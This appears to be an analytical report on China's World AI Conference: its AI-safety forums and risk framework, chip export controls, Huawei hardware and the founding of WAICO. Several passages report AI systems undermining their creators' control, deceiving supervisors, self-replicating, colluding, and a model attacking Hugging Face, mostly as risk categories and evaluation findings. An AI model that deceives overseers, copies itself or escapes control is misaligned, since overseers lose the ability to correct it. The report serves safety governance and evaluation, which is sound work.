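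Geoffrey Hinton's trip to the 2025 conference appears to have been his first to China. Before it opened, he met Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, together with Andrew Yao, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. Chen said that Shanghai was coordinating development with safety. During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. He told Long that AI posed several safety risks and had to remain under human control, and that countries had good reason to cooperate on this.

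The official summaries do not specify which risks came up. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, since his public speeches at the conference focused heavily on such dangers. If so, a member of the Politburo heard the argument directly from one of its best-known supporters. But the city also gets good publicity from a meeting with a Nobel laureate, and Chen's published remarks were so general that he could have made them to almost any visitor. The Politburo had also received advice from within China when Zheng Nanning briefed it that April.

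Hinton had come to Shanghai early for the fourth International Dialogues on AI Safety, held from 22 to 25 July. Leading computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada have run the series since 2023. The 2025 meeting ended with the Shanghai Consensus, which calls on frontier developers to give assurances that their systems are safe, countries to commit to verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, and funders to invest in safe-by-design research. A verifiable red line might be a ban on AI systems copying themselves without permission, provided that inspectors could detect the copying.

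Earlier statements from the series had mostly described the danger as a future one. In Shanghai, the scientists wrote that some AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control.

Besides Hinton, Bengio and Yao, the signatories included Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's AI governance institute, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the US-based Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, also signed, as did a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun. The signatures do not commit any government or company to anything, but they suggest that prominent people in Beijing can warn publicly about AI escaping human control without damaging their standing, even though Chinese officials closely manage public debate.

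### The risk framework and its first test

For researchers, the most useful product of the 2025 conference was probably the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It is a guide for developers on managing severe risks from general-purpose models, and according to Concordia AI, it was China's first comprehensive framework of this kind.

The framework covers seven kinds of risk:

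- **Cyber offence:** AI that helps people attack computer systems.
- **Biological and chemical risks:** AI that helps people make or use such weapons.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** AI that changes people's beliefs or behaviour in harmful ways.
- **Uncontrolled AI research:** AI that develops further AI without adequate human oversight.
- **Deception and scheming:** AI that misleads the people who supervise it in order to pursue its own aims.
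- **Self-replication:** AI that copies itself to other machines.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that work together against people's interests.

The paper sets two thresholds for deciding how a developer should respond. The lower is a "yellow line", an early warning that a model is getting close to a dangerous ability. The higher is a "red line", beyond which the paper classes the risk as intolerable. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, so its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control the model's deployment. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development, its deployment or both.

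The laboratory tested 18 advanced models, with help from Concordia AI's technical staff. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most reached the yellow zone for persuasion. Most stayed in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, reached yellow. The testers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said that firmer conclusions would need more detailed study.

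These results were fairly reassuring in July 2025, but they are a poor guide to later models. The finding on cyber offence has looked especially dated since an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face.

A more lasting problem is that developers apply the framework to themselves. A company will find it hardest to suspend a project when its new model is far more capable than its rivals', which is also when the red lines matter most. American labs' safety policies have the same weakness. Publishing the thresholds in advance still helps, because outsiders can notice if a developer later changes them.

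The framework is part of SafeWork, a larger programme at the laboratory that also includes research on mathematically checking code written by AI agents and a model trained to reason about safety before it answers. Zhou also proposed five levels of AI, with safety standards that rise with capability. At the fourth level, where a system outperforms 99 per cent of human experts in many fields, he would require it to be able to reflect on its own behaviour. The 45-degree law had therefore led to research within a year, although mostly at the institution Zhou runs.

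### The forums of 2026

Concordia AI's 2026 event was called the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. Bengio, Zhou and Xue took part again, along with Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, and Alondra Nelson, an American sociologist who led the White House science office for part of 2022. Concordia AI published its key takeaways on 11 August, highlighting global governance, open-weight models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

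Open weights were an awkward subject because Xi had just praised open source in his keynote. A year earlier, Schmidt had raised the problem that users can strip out the safeguards, which is hard to fix because a developer cannot take back weights it has published. Concordia AI returned to the subject in September with an article on whether it was safe for China to open-source its best models.

On 19 July Concordia AI also launched version 2.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform at the conference. The first version covered models from 15 developers and four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It gave each model a Risk Index that reflected both its dangerous abilities and its safeguards, so a very capable model could still score low if it reliably refused harmful requests.

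The first results, for the third quarter of 2025, showed risks growing in all four areas. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the highest index on record had risen over the previous year by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for cyber offence and 17 per cent for chemical risks. The risk indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had stayed low. Three Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, had early spikes in cyber risk that later subsided. Publishing a comparison in which American models looked safer than some of China's most popular ones is a good sign of the Beijing organisation's independence.

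The later results are harder to interpret. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Its update of 12 August, after the relaunch, reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Models' abilities may have grown faster than their safeguards, but part of the rise could also come from a change in how version 2.0 measures risk. The platform also uses its own scale, so a model that crosses one of its thresholds has not necessarily crossed a red line in the 2025 framework.

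CnAISDA held its closed dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure the evening before the relaunch. Andrew Yao opened it by naming three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the decline of people's own thinking as they rely on AI. He argued that trust would come from open methods, shared standards and tests that others can repeat. Xue Lan spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, Xu Wei of Tsinghua about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory about a "maturity model" for AI safety. Maturity models usually grade how well developed an organisation's procedures are.

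The participants, who included members of the British, American, Dutch and Singaporean delegations, then discussed whether countries could recognise one another's standards. Despite the event's title, the account by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance does not mention power grids, banks or any other specific infrastructure. The discussion may have been mainly about testing methods, or the institute may have left out the sensitive parts.

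Cybersecurity was a concern elsewhere at the conference. Concordia AI put it in the title of its 28 July summary, next to Xi's name. Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up* describes concern shifting from harmful text produced by language models to autonomous agents.

The most practical proposal Alvin Wang Graylin heard came from a session on cooperation over artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most human work. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, he explains that countries could cooperate without adopting the same laws. They would need common terms for AI incidents, a common reporting format and agreed thresholds for deciding which incidents are serious. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their navies while remaining adversaries.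 Several of Graylin's contacts also suggested, unprompted, an international standard for safety tests along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency's work.

### How much of the conference is about safety?

The 2025 conference added a plenary on safety but barely increased the number of smaller forums on the subject. Of more than 100 such forums, Concordia AI counted 16 on safety and governance, one more than the year before. This is a rough measure because small panels and large public events count equally, and some of the governance forums may have barely covered frontier risks. Sixth Tone found that the most common subject in 2026 was AI applications, followed by computing power.

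A better way to judge influence is to follow particular ideas. The 45-degree law is the clearest success because it has a known author and an official later praised it by name. Early warning is a more doubtful case. Bengio called for it in 2024, and during the 2025 conference Concordia AI held a private workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with partners from Tsinghua, Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment. Xi called for early warning and emergency response in 2026, in the speech where he mentioned loss of control. But Chinese officials also use these terms for floods and epidemics, and he could easily have got them from his own advisers.

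Researchers like Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory would probably advise regulators even if WAIC had no safety forums. At the 2024 forum, he described his institution's part in a group drafting a standard for testing the safety of generative AI. The forums add a yearly opportunity for foreign specialists to hear about this work and challenge it.

### A maturing safety community, or just compliance?

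Paul Triolo and Graylin both attended the 2026 conference, and their accounts appear in the same collection, but they came away with different impressions.

Triolo thought the safety community had developed a great deal in a year. China has spread the work across a network, so he now thinks foreign observers were wrong to ask where its AI safety institute was. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds many of the testing tools, including OpenCompass, a platform that runs hundreds of benchmarks on open and proprietary models. In Beijing, Tsinghua and an institute led by the scientist Zeng Yi work more on which risks to test for, including catastrophic ones. In his 2026 talk, Zhou described a single process for testing models and agents throughout their development, which Triolo took as a sign that the Shanghai laboratory treats safety as an engineering problem.

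Graylin's contacts were much less encouraging about the companies. He reports that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of following government rules, which they already find burdensome, and give little priority to loss of control. He heard that regulators care mainly about controlling information. Several contacts blamed American chip restrictions, arguing that a lab short of computing power will test less thoroughly. That argument clearly serves Chinese labs, but thorough testing does use computing power that they could otherwise use for training.

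The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Triolo mostly describes research institutes, while Graylin describes companies and regulators. Graylin accepts that some safety institutions are paying more attention to loss of control. Triolo admits that Shanghai AI Laboratory builds its own models and may also be judging its competitors'. He also sees little public evidence that the laboratory has the legal power to inspect the models of companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. They mainly disagree about whether the institutes' work will change what the companies do.

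Some evidence from before the conference supports Graylin. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. If those models came from companies that had signed the safety commitments, the promise to test had not yet produced adequate protection. CAICT's 2026 safety assessments may not pressure companies much either. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies are invited to register for them, so a developer that expects a bad result can presumably stay away.

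There is also evidence that regulators' interests are widening, as Triolo suggests. TC260, the standards committee, made the safety of AI agents one of its six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A related report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. It deals mainly with everyday problems such as data leaks and agents using tools without permission, but it also covers limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The forums were one likely cause, and another was the popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, which had drawn much attention to the subject.

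Graylin's description of the regulators now looks too narrow, given the regulator's September warning about loss of control and TC260's new framework. His account of the companies has held up better. The most promising exception is Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, but that was one company waiting two weeks.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The best evidence for Triolo's view would be an outside evaluator testing a leading company's model before release, with the power to require access. Voluntary outside testing would be weaker evidence, though still an improvement on companies testing themselves.

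It would also help to know what developers do when a model fails a safety test. If a Chinese developer voluntarily withheld or changed a model because it gave dangerous help with biology, Graylin's claim that labs do only what the rules require would be hard to defend. For GLM-5.3, the useful details would be what Z.ai tested during the two weeks, what it found, and whether it would have kept the weights private after a bad result.

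The contents of mandatory tests are better evidence of regulators' priorities than speeches or voluntary frameworks. A developer might have to show that its model refuses to help with weapons and doesn't deceive its testers, or mainly that it avoids forbidden political topics. Regulators might also enforce only the political tests, so records of why models failed would reveal more than a list of tests.

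Outsiders could test the labs' complaint about chips if Chinese companies published the share of their computing power that they use for safety work. They could compare that share with the 10 per cent of research effort that Zhang Ya-Qin proposed in 2024, and track it as more chips become available. A lab that did too little safety work only because chips were scarce should put some of the new capacity into testing, while one that treats safety as a formality would use nearly all of it to train and run its models.

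## What does the exhibition show about Chinese AI under export controls?

Chinese companies have adapted to American chip controls but are still constrained by them. Huawei now sells machines that link hundreds of its slower chips, and in 2026 it exhibited part of one designed to link 8,192. But frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, according to people who attended that year's conference. The models and robots on show also support China's offer of cheap, open AI to other countries, though Beijing complicated that offer in October 2026 by proposing its own export controls.

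### What the United States restricts

Exporters need an American licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, but the details keep changing. The US government halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the limits, in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In May 2026 it confirmed that the licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to overseas data centres that rent significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires one for advanced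 chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get their licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Washington has tightened only some of its controls. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The H200 is one generation older than the Nvidia Blackwell chips that Chinese labs have been renting abroad.

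### How Huawei makes up for slower chips

Huawei's main contribution to the 2024 conference was an argument by Zhang Ping'an, who ran its cloud business. He admitted that China was short of computing power but said it could still lead in AI by improving whole systems, Reuters reported at the time. In 2025 Huawei exhibited the CloudMatrix 384, a machine that links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, and in 2026 it exhibited the Atlas 950 SuperPoD.

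Training a large model takes far more calculation than one chip can do in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. After each step, the chips exchange results before starting the next one. If the connections are slow, the chips sit idle while they wait for data. A cluster's useful speed is therefore the number of chips, multiplied by the speed of each, multiplied by the share of time they spend calculating. If a Huawei chip is a third as fast as an Nvidia chip, three Huawei chips can replace one Nvidia chip only if they don't spend a larger share of their time waiting.

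Export controls keep Huawei from getting the best chipmaking tools, so it can't easily make each chip faster. Instead, it uses more chips and works on the connections between them. Chinese contacts told Alvin Wang Graylin that a usable domestic version of the most advanced tool, which prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, was about five years away.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips in one cabinet with electrical cables. Tao (2026) explains in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* that electrical signals deteriorate beyond about a metre, which makes it hard to add more cabinets. Huawei uses electrical links inside each cabinet and optical fibre between cabinets. Its chips also share one system of memory addresses, so each can use data stored elsewhere in the machine almost as if the data were in its own memory.

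The table compares the 2025 Huawei system with the NVL72, using estimates that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published in April 2025. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The figures here are for calculations with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training.

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei divided by Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
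| Total speed | 180 petaflops | 300 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Speed per chip | 2.5 petaflops | 0.78 petaflops | 0.31 |
| Electric power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per petaflop | 0.81 kW | 1.86 kW | 2.3 |

Huawei's machine is faster in total, but it needs more than five times as many chips and uses over twice as much electricity for the same amount of calculation. This comparison uses peak speeds, and real training runs reach only part of them on either machine. China has plenty of generating capacity, so it can tolerate the extra power use. A poorer country that bought the same machine might find the extra electricity much harder to supply.

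The Atlas 950 displayed in 2026 had one-eighth of the advertised maximum number of chips. Tao describes 16 cabinets with 64 AI chips each, or 1,024 in all, and says the design can grow to 8,192. Graylin calls it an 8,192-chip system, but that figure is the design's maximum.

By Tao's figures, the 1,024-chip version reaches 1,000 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, a faster and less precise format. That is about one petaflop per chip, compared with about five for a Blackwell chip in the NVL72, by Nvidia's specifications. The full Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips, would therefore match roughly 1,600 Blackwell chips, or about 22 NVL72 cabinets. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, says the full Huawei system takes up 160 cabinets. Its chips work as one machine, however, while the 22 Nvidia cabinets would have to be connected over a slower network.

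The optical links use a lot of power. In September 2026 Huawei announced a 4,096-chip system built around its next chip, the Ascend 960, which uses 5,500 units of a new optical design in place of 40,000 conventional modules. Huawei expects this to save more than 550 kilowatts (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026), about as much as an entire CloudMatrix 384 uses.

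More chips also mean more breakdowns. Tao notes that Meta's 16,000-chip cluster stopped 419 times in 54 days while training Llama 3.1, nearly eight times a day, and blames the way conventional clusters connect their servers. But faulty hardware caused many of those stoppages, and a company that replaces one fast chip with five slow ones has more hardware that can fail. Huawei's cloud service for the Ascend 950 has a recovery system designed to keep training going for 40 days and to restart within ten minutes of a failure, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

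Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so moving a model to Huawei's chips takes engineering time that a lab could spend improving the model. Huawei finished open-sourcing its own platform, CANN, at the end of 2025, and Tao reports that it has more than 3,500 active developers a month, a small community compared with Nvidia's.

Graylin and Triolo disagree a little about what the big machines are good for. Graylin thinks they are an expensive but workable way to speed up training, and much less effective at lowering the cost of each answer a model gives. Triolo thinks they should suit both high-volume use and the training of mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model and so need chips to exchange data constantly. Both could be right, because a machine can serve many users and still cost more per answer than Nvidia's.

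### What the machines on show do not prove

The practitioners Graylin met put Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones, and one described them as "less than H100", an Nvidia chip from 2022. The published speeds support this. An H100 reaches about two petaflops with 8-bit numbers, twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950. Tao, in an otherwise promotional article, says that on some measures Chinese chips may trail Nvidia's by eight to ten years.

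For this reason, Graylin reports, frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class chips that Chinese labs reach through partners abroad. The exhibition could easily give the opposite impression. Moore Threads, Biren, Enflame and MetaX, four other Chinese chip designers, also showed large clusters, and Triolo saw labels describing them as tested or "ready" for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and others. Such a label probably means only that the cluster can run the finished model, which may have been trained on other chips. Sixth Tone found companies at the conference trying to make models trained mainly on Nvidia chips perform better on Chinese ones.

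Zhipu trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei's chips, according to Triolo, which is some evidence of serious training on Chinese hardware. But he expects the first users of the Atlas 950 to be Huawei, state-backed clouds, telecom operators and laboratories that need a fully Chinese system. A lab with reliable access to Nvidia chips would first move smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning and running finished models, to the Atlas 950 and keep its most important training on Nvidia.

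Huawei's sales are more impressive than its chips. It said at the conference that it had installed more than 750 of the older 384-chip systems, and by September it reported more than 1,000 systems using the same chip. If all of those were full-size, they would contain about 384,000 chips. The system counts are Huawei's own, and they don't measure how much the systems are used.

The full Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips, was due in the fourth quarter of 2026. In September Huawei said Ascend 950 systems had entered commercial use, but did not give their size. It began selling computing time on Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September and to overseas customers on 30 November. The product had therefore shipped in some form by early December, but it is not established that any customer had received the full system.

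Supporters of the export controls can cite the two-generation gap and the wasted engineering time as evidence that the controls work, since they were meant to produce both. Graylin cites congressional projections that China will not make an equivalent of the H200 until 2028. Huawei may do so sooner, since it plans to release the Ascend 960 in 2027 with about two petaflops per chip, roughly the H200's speed. But supply may matter more than speed, and the announced speeds don't show how many chips Huawei can make. Triolo expects the Shanghai chipmaker SMIC to expand its advanced production, with the government helping to decide which designers get the capacity.

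Critics reply that training abroad and building bigger machines are the adaptations the controls were supposed to prevent, and that China will keep them even if Washington later relaxes its rules. Graylin takes a middle position. He thinks the controls put Chinese AI at a real disadvantage at the frontier, but that tightening them further would achieve less and less.

The November rule will test his view because it targets the offshore data centres he considers essential to frontier training. It covers chip exports and transfers, so it should affect new deliveries most, and Chinese labs may still be able to rent chips that are already installed. If their models keep pace through 2027 without new supplies of Blackwell chips, the critics will have a much stronger case.

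### Kimi K3 and the shrinking field of models

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released the day before the 2026 conference opened, has more than 2 trillion parameters. DigiChina called the timing "seemingly coordinated" with the event, though a company would have good reason to launch a product while the industry is gathered in Shanghai, even without instructions from Beijing. A woman on Moonshot's stand told Samm Sacks that K3 was "the next DeepSeek moment".

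K3 is good evidence that a Chinese lab can build a powerful model despite the controls, but not that it can do so with Chinese chips. Triolo says Moonshot has allegedly used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, and he expects the company to keep its main training on Nvidia chips for as long as it can get thousands of them.

Graylin writes that the exhibition had far fewer models in 2026 than in 2025, when it had more than 100. His 2025 figure is uncertain, because the organisers' count, reported by Reuters, was about 40 large language models. He may have been counting smaller models or several versions of the same one. But his explanation for the drop is convincing. Chinese customers pay for AI-generated video but very little for text models and general assistants, so a company without a rich parent or foreign customers has trouble covering its costs. He says DeepSeek is now partly state-owned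 and has no conventional business model.

The surviving labs increasingly depend on sales abroad, which Graylin calls their main source of growth. They would therefore suffer if Washington discouraged other countries from using Chinese models, or if Beijing restricted exports of those models.

### Robots

Robots took up an entire floor in 2026, and Graylin counted more than 200 robotics firms. Sixth Tone reported that some of the machines danced awkwardly and others took six minutes to make a cup of tea. A few companies had moved on from stunts and showed robots for inspection, logistics and factory work.

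China's strength in robotics is hardware. Sacks visited stands showing actuators, the motorised joints that let a robot move and carry weight. The smallest, used in fingers, are hard to make well but very important for delicate factory tasks. Unitree, the best-known robotics exhibitor, makes its own components, although workers still do about 80 per cent of its assembly by hand. Graylin estimates that it produced 30,000 to 40,000 four-legged robots in 2025 but only 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids. He believes it is the only Chinese robot maker that can currently ship worldwide and supply customers with spare parts.

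American chip controls do little to prevent the manufacture of robot joints and legs, but they affect the software that lets a robot grasp unfamiliar objects, because training it takes a lot of computing power. Graylin considers this software the industry's real weakness and advises judging Chinese robotics by progress in this software, not by the number of machines sold. The dancing robots are consistent with his view, since they follow a fixed routine, which would not be enough to make tea in an unfamiliar kitchen.

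Exhibitors said openly that too many companies were making similar products at falling prices. They expected mergers and failures within one or two years, so the presence of 200 firms is partly a sign of an overcrowded market.

### Why the products matter to the diplomats

At the opening ceremony, China's leaders offer cheap, open AI to poorer countries, and the exhibition lets visiting ministers judge the products for themselves. Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, thinks the offer is more attractive than most Chinese proposals on technology governance because developing countries can't afford the best American models and have few cheap, open American alternatives.

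Running a large model takes a lot of hardware, even when its weights are free. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, many times more than the memory of any single AI chip. A government that downloads K3 therefore has to own or rent a cluster to run it. This makes Huawei's machines important to Chinese diplomacy even if they are never used to train a frontier model, because running a model is easier than training one. Overseas customers can now rent that capacity from Huawei's cloud without buying 16 cabinets.

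The newest American rule may help Huawei find those customers, because it adds paperwork for companies in Indonesia and Thailand that want to buy Nvidia's chips. Indonesia has signed the treaty for China's AI organisation, and Thailand's prime minister spoke at the 2026 opening. Some companies there may consider Huawei's chips instead, but these are slower and cost more to run, and Huawei may not have many to spare while Chinese demand is so high.

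The 2026 exhibition's emphasis on low cost also suits this market. Sixth Tone noted that many companies cared less about having the most powerful model than about lowering the cost of each query. Huawei showed an air-cooled 96-chip system that customers can install in an ordinary machine room without adding pipes for liquid cooling. A hospital group or a small country's tax office is far more likely to want this system than an Atlas 950.

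### China's own controls

In July 2026, the month of Xi's speech, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that China was considering tighter controls on exports of advanced AI models and chip technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials had already discussed restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones, with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Yet lab leaders at the conference told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. He thought the labs might not have heard about the plans, officials might disagree among themselves, or the restrictions might be narrower than a general move away from open weights.

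The proposal that followed on 16 October fits the last of these best. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry published a draft revision of China's list of controlled technologies, with 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) set a 15 November deadline for comments. The only part that took effect at once requires companies to register with MOFCOM before they export any of the listed technologies, for example by selling or licensing the intellectual property to a foreign buyer. There was no sign of a final list by early December, so saying that China has already restricted its AI models is misleading.

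The draft would ban some exports, including AI systems that generate and mutate malicious code, core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists design technology for some advanced AI chips. A larger group of technologies would need a licence. According to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), this group includes AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities and models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. The draft names no models, but Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size.

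The way a developer supplies a restricted model abroad matters as much as the model's size. The table is based on the explanation a MOFCOM spokesperson gave to Xinhua.

| How a company supplies a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through its website or app, or an interface that other programs can call | No export licence |
| By publishing it as open source | Automatic licence |
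| On the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| By installing it locally for a foreign customer | Export licence |

Open-weight releases can therefore continue under the draft. The controls do not cover technology that is already public, so nobody needs permission to keep using published weights. It is unclear whether any developer published a new model above the 2-trillion threshold in the weeks after 16 October.

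The spokesperson promised automatic licences, approved almost as soon as a company applies, but companies would still have to apply, so the ministry would learn of each model's release beforehand. If Beijing later decided that a model was too dangerous or too valuable to give away, it would already have a procedure for stopping the release. The security concern is reasonable, but the same list includes solar manufacturing technology, which suggests that Beijing also wants to protect Chinese industry.

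The rules would be awkward for some of the countries China most wants to help. A government that worries about foreign access to its data might prefer to run a Chinese model in its own data centre, but that would need an ordinary licence. Using the model over the internet would not need a licence, but the customer would depend on a company in China to keep the service running. The spokesperson promised easier exports for members of the new Shanghai organisation. This would give Beijing a practical benefit to offer governments that join.

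China will next require export licences for certain legged robots and related components, software and technology, starting on 29 December 2026, according to TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives the official reason, that these robots can also do military work such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The ministry promised to approve applications that meet its requirements and said the measure followed common international practice. Washington justifies its chip controls in much the same way, and Xi had objected to that reasoning in Shanghai four months earlier.

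## How did the conference produce an international organisation?

China used WAIC to propose WAICO, to invite members and, a year later, to bring them together for the signing. It did much of the persuading elsewhere, at regional summits and through its diplomats. By early December 2026, 38 countries had joined as founding members. China had ratified the founding agreement and Russia had accepted it, but it was unclear whether WAICO had started any work of its own.

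### From proposal to treaty

| Date | Step | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2025 | Li Qiang proposes the organisation | WAIC opening ceremony |
| 26 July 2025 | Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invites countries to help prepare it | WAIC ministerial meeting |
| 1 November 2025 | Xi Jinping promotes it to Asia-Pacific leaders | APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea |
| 17 June 2026 | Officials announce faster preparations | Government press conference |
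| 16 July 2026 | 29 countries sign the agreement | Shanghai, the day before WAIC |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi announces the organisation | WAIC opening ceremony |
| 30–31 July 2026 | Eight more countries sign | Diplomatic channels, after WAIC |
| 6 November 2026 | China ratifies | National legislature |

The conference contributed most at the start of the process. According to Cao, Li proposed a body to support open, inclusive and equitable AI development, which gave other governments few specifics to accept or reject. But he made the proposal in front of a large foreign audience, and Ma could discuss it with ministers the same afternoon. Published accounts don't name any government that agreed to join that day.

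Xi took the idea to APEC that autumn. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' part of the summit, which left him free to present China as the champion of cooperation on AI. The results were modest, as only five APEC members besides China, out of 21 in total, are among the 37 countries publicly named as members of WAICO: Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, Russia and Vietnam. South Korea, which hosted the summit, is not one of the 37.

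Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and most of Central Asia, were much more willing. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces an earlier declaration in which the group's leaders favoured coordinating "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards". Li had used almost the same words in Shanghai in 2024. All ten SCO members except India later signed the WAICO agreement.

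China could also look for members at the UN. Caixin Global reports that the project accelerated after China and Zambia promoted AI capacity-building at UN headquarters in New York. Zambia became a founding member, but that is weak evidence that the New York campaign persuaded other countries to join.

On 17 June 2026, officials presenting a white paper on reforming global governance said that China was stepping up its preparations for WAICO and welcomed all parties (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The white paper was about global governance in general, so Beijing evidently regards WAICO as part of a larger project than AI policy. CGTN (2026) described WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

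It is unclear where governments negotiated the text, or how much they changed. Less than a year passed between the proposal and the signing, which is fast for a treaty with 29 parties. China may have written most of the text, or the obligations may be light enough that few governments needed to argue over them.

The officials who signed on 16 July came from different parts of their governments. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the foreign ministers of Laos and Pakistan, who are both also deputy prime ministers, alongside Kazakhstan's AI minister and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs. Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the president's office. Some of these governments probably saw WAICO mainly as diplomacy and others as a source of investment or technology.

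The Shanghai Municipal Government's closing summary of the 2026 conference lists the signing as one of its major outcomes. The conference deserves only part of the credit, since the signing took place before the conference opened and China could have held the ceremony in Beijing or New York. But the conference's fixed date in July gave the negotiators a deadline, and its opening the next morning let Xi announce the result to an audience that included several foreign leaders.

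Eight more countries joined outside the conference. Dominica's ambassador to China signed on 30 July, and representatives of Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to Fudan University. Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, the acting head of the embassy signed for Vietnam, and ambassadors signed for the rest. Xinhua reported that the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November, but did not name the latest one. The term "founding member" therefore includes countries that signed after the founding ceremony.

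### What the agreement contains

The fullest account of the agreement is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. According to SESEC, WAICO will have two main organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies as needed.

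Any state can join. The Council can also grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, which would let a cautious government or a UN agency follow the work without joining.

The agreement's stated purposes are broad. According to the Foreign Ministry's summary, WAICO will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", which Beijing also uses for the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure investment programme. SESEC also lists respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". A member that heavily censors its AI systems could cite either principle if another member complained.

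SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO's work:

- **Capacity-building:** exchanges on policy, training, joint research and wider access to AI technology and services.
- **Matching supply with demand:** helping members find AI products and partners that suit their national conditions, and building open-source projects together.
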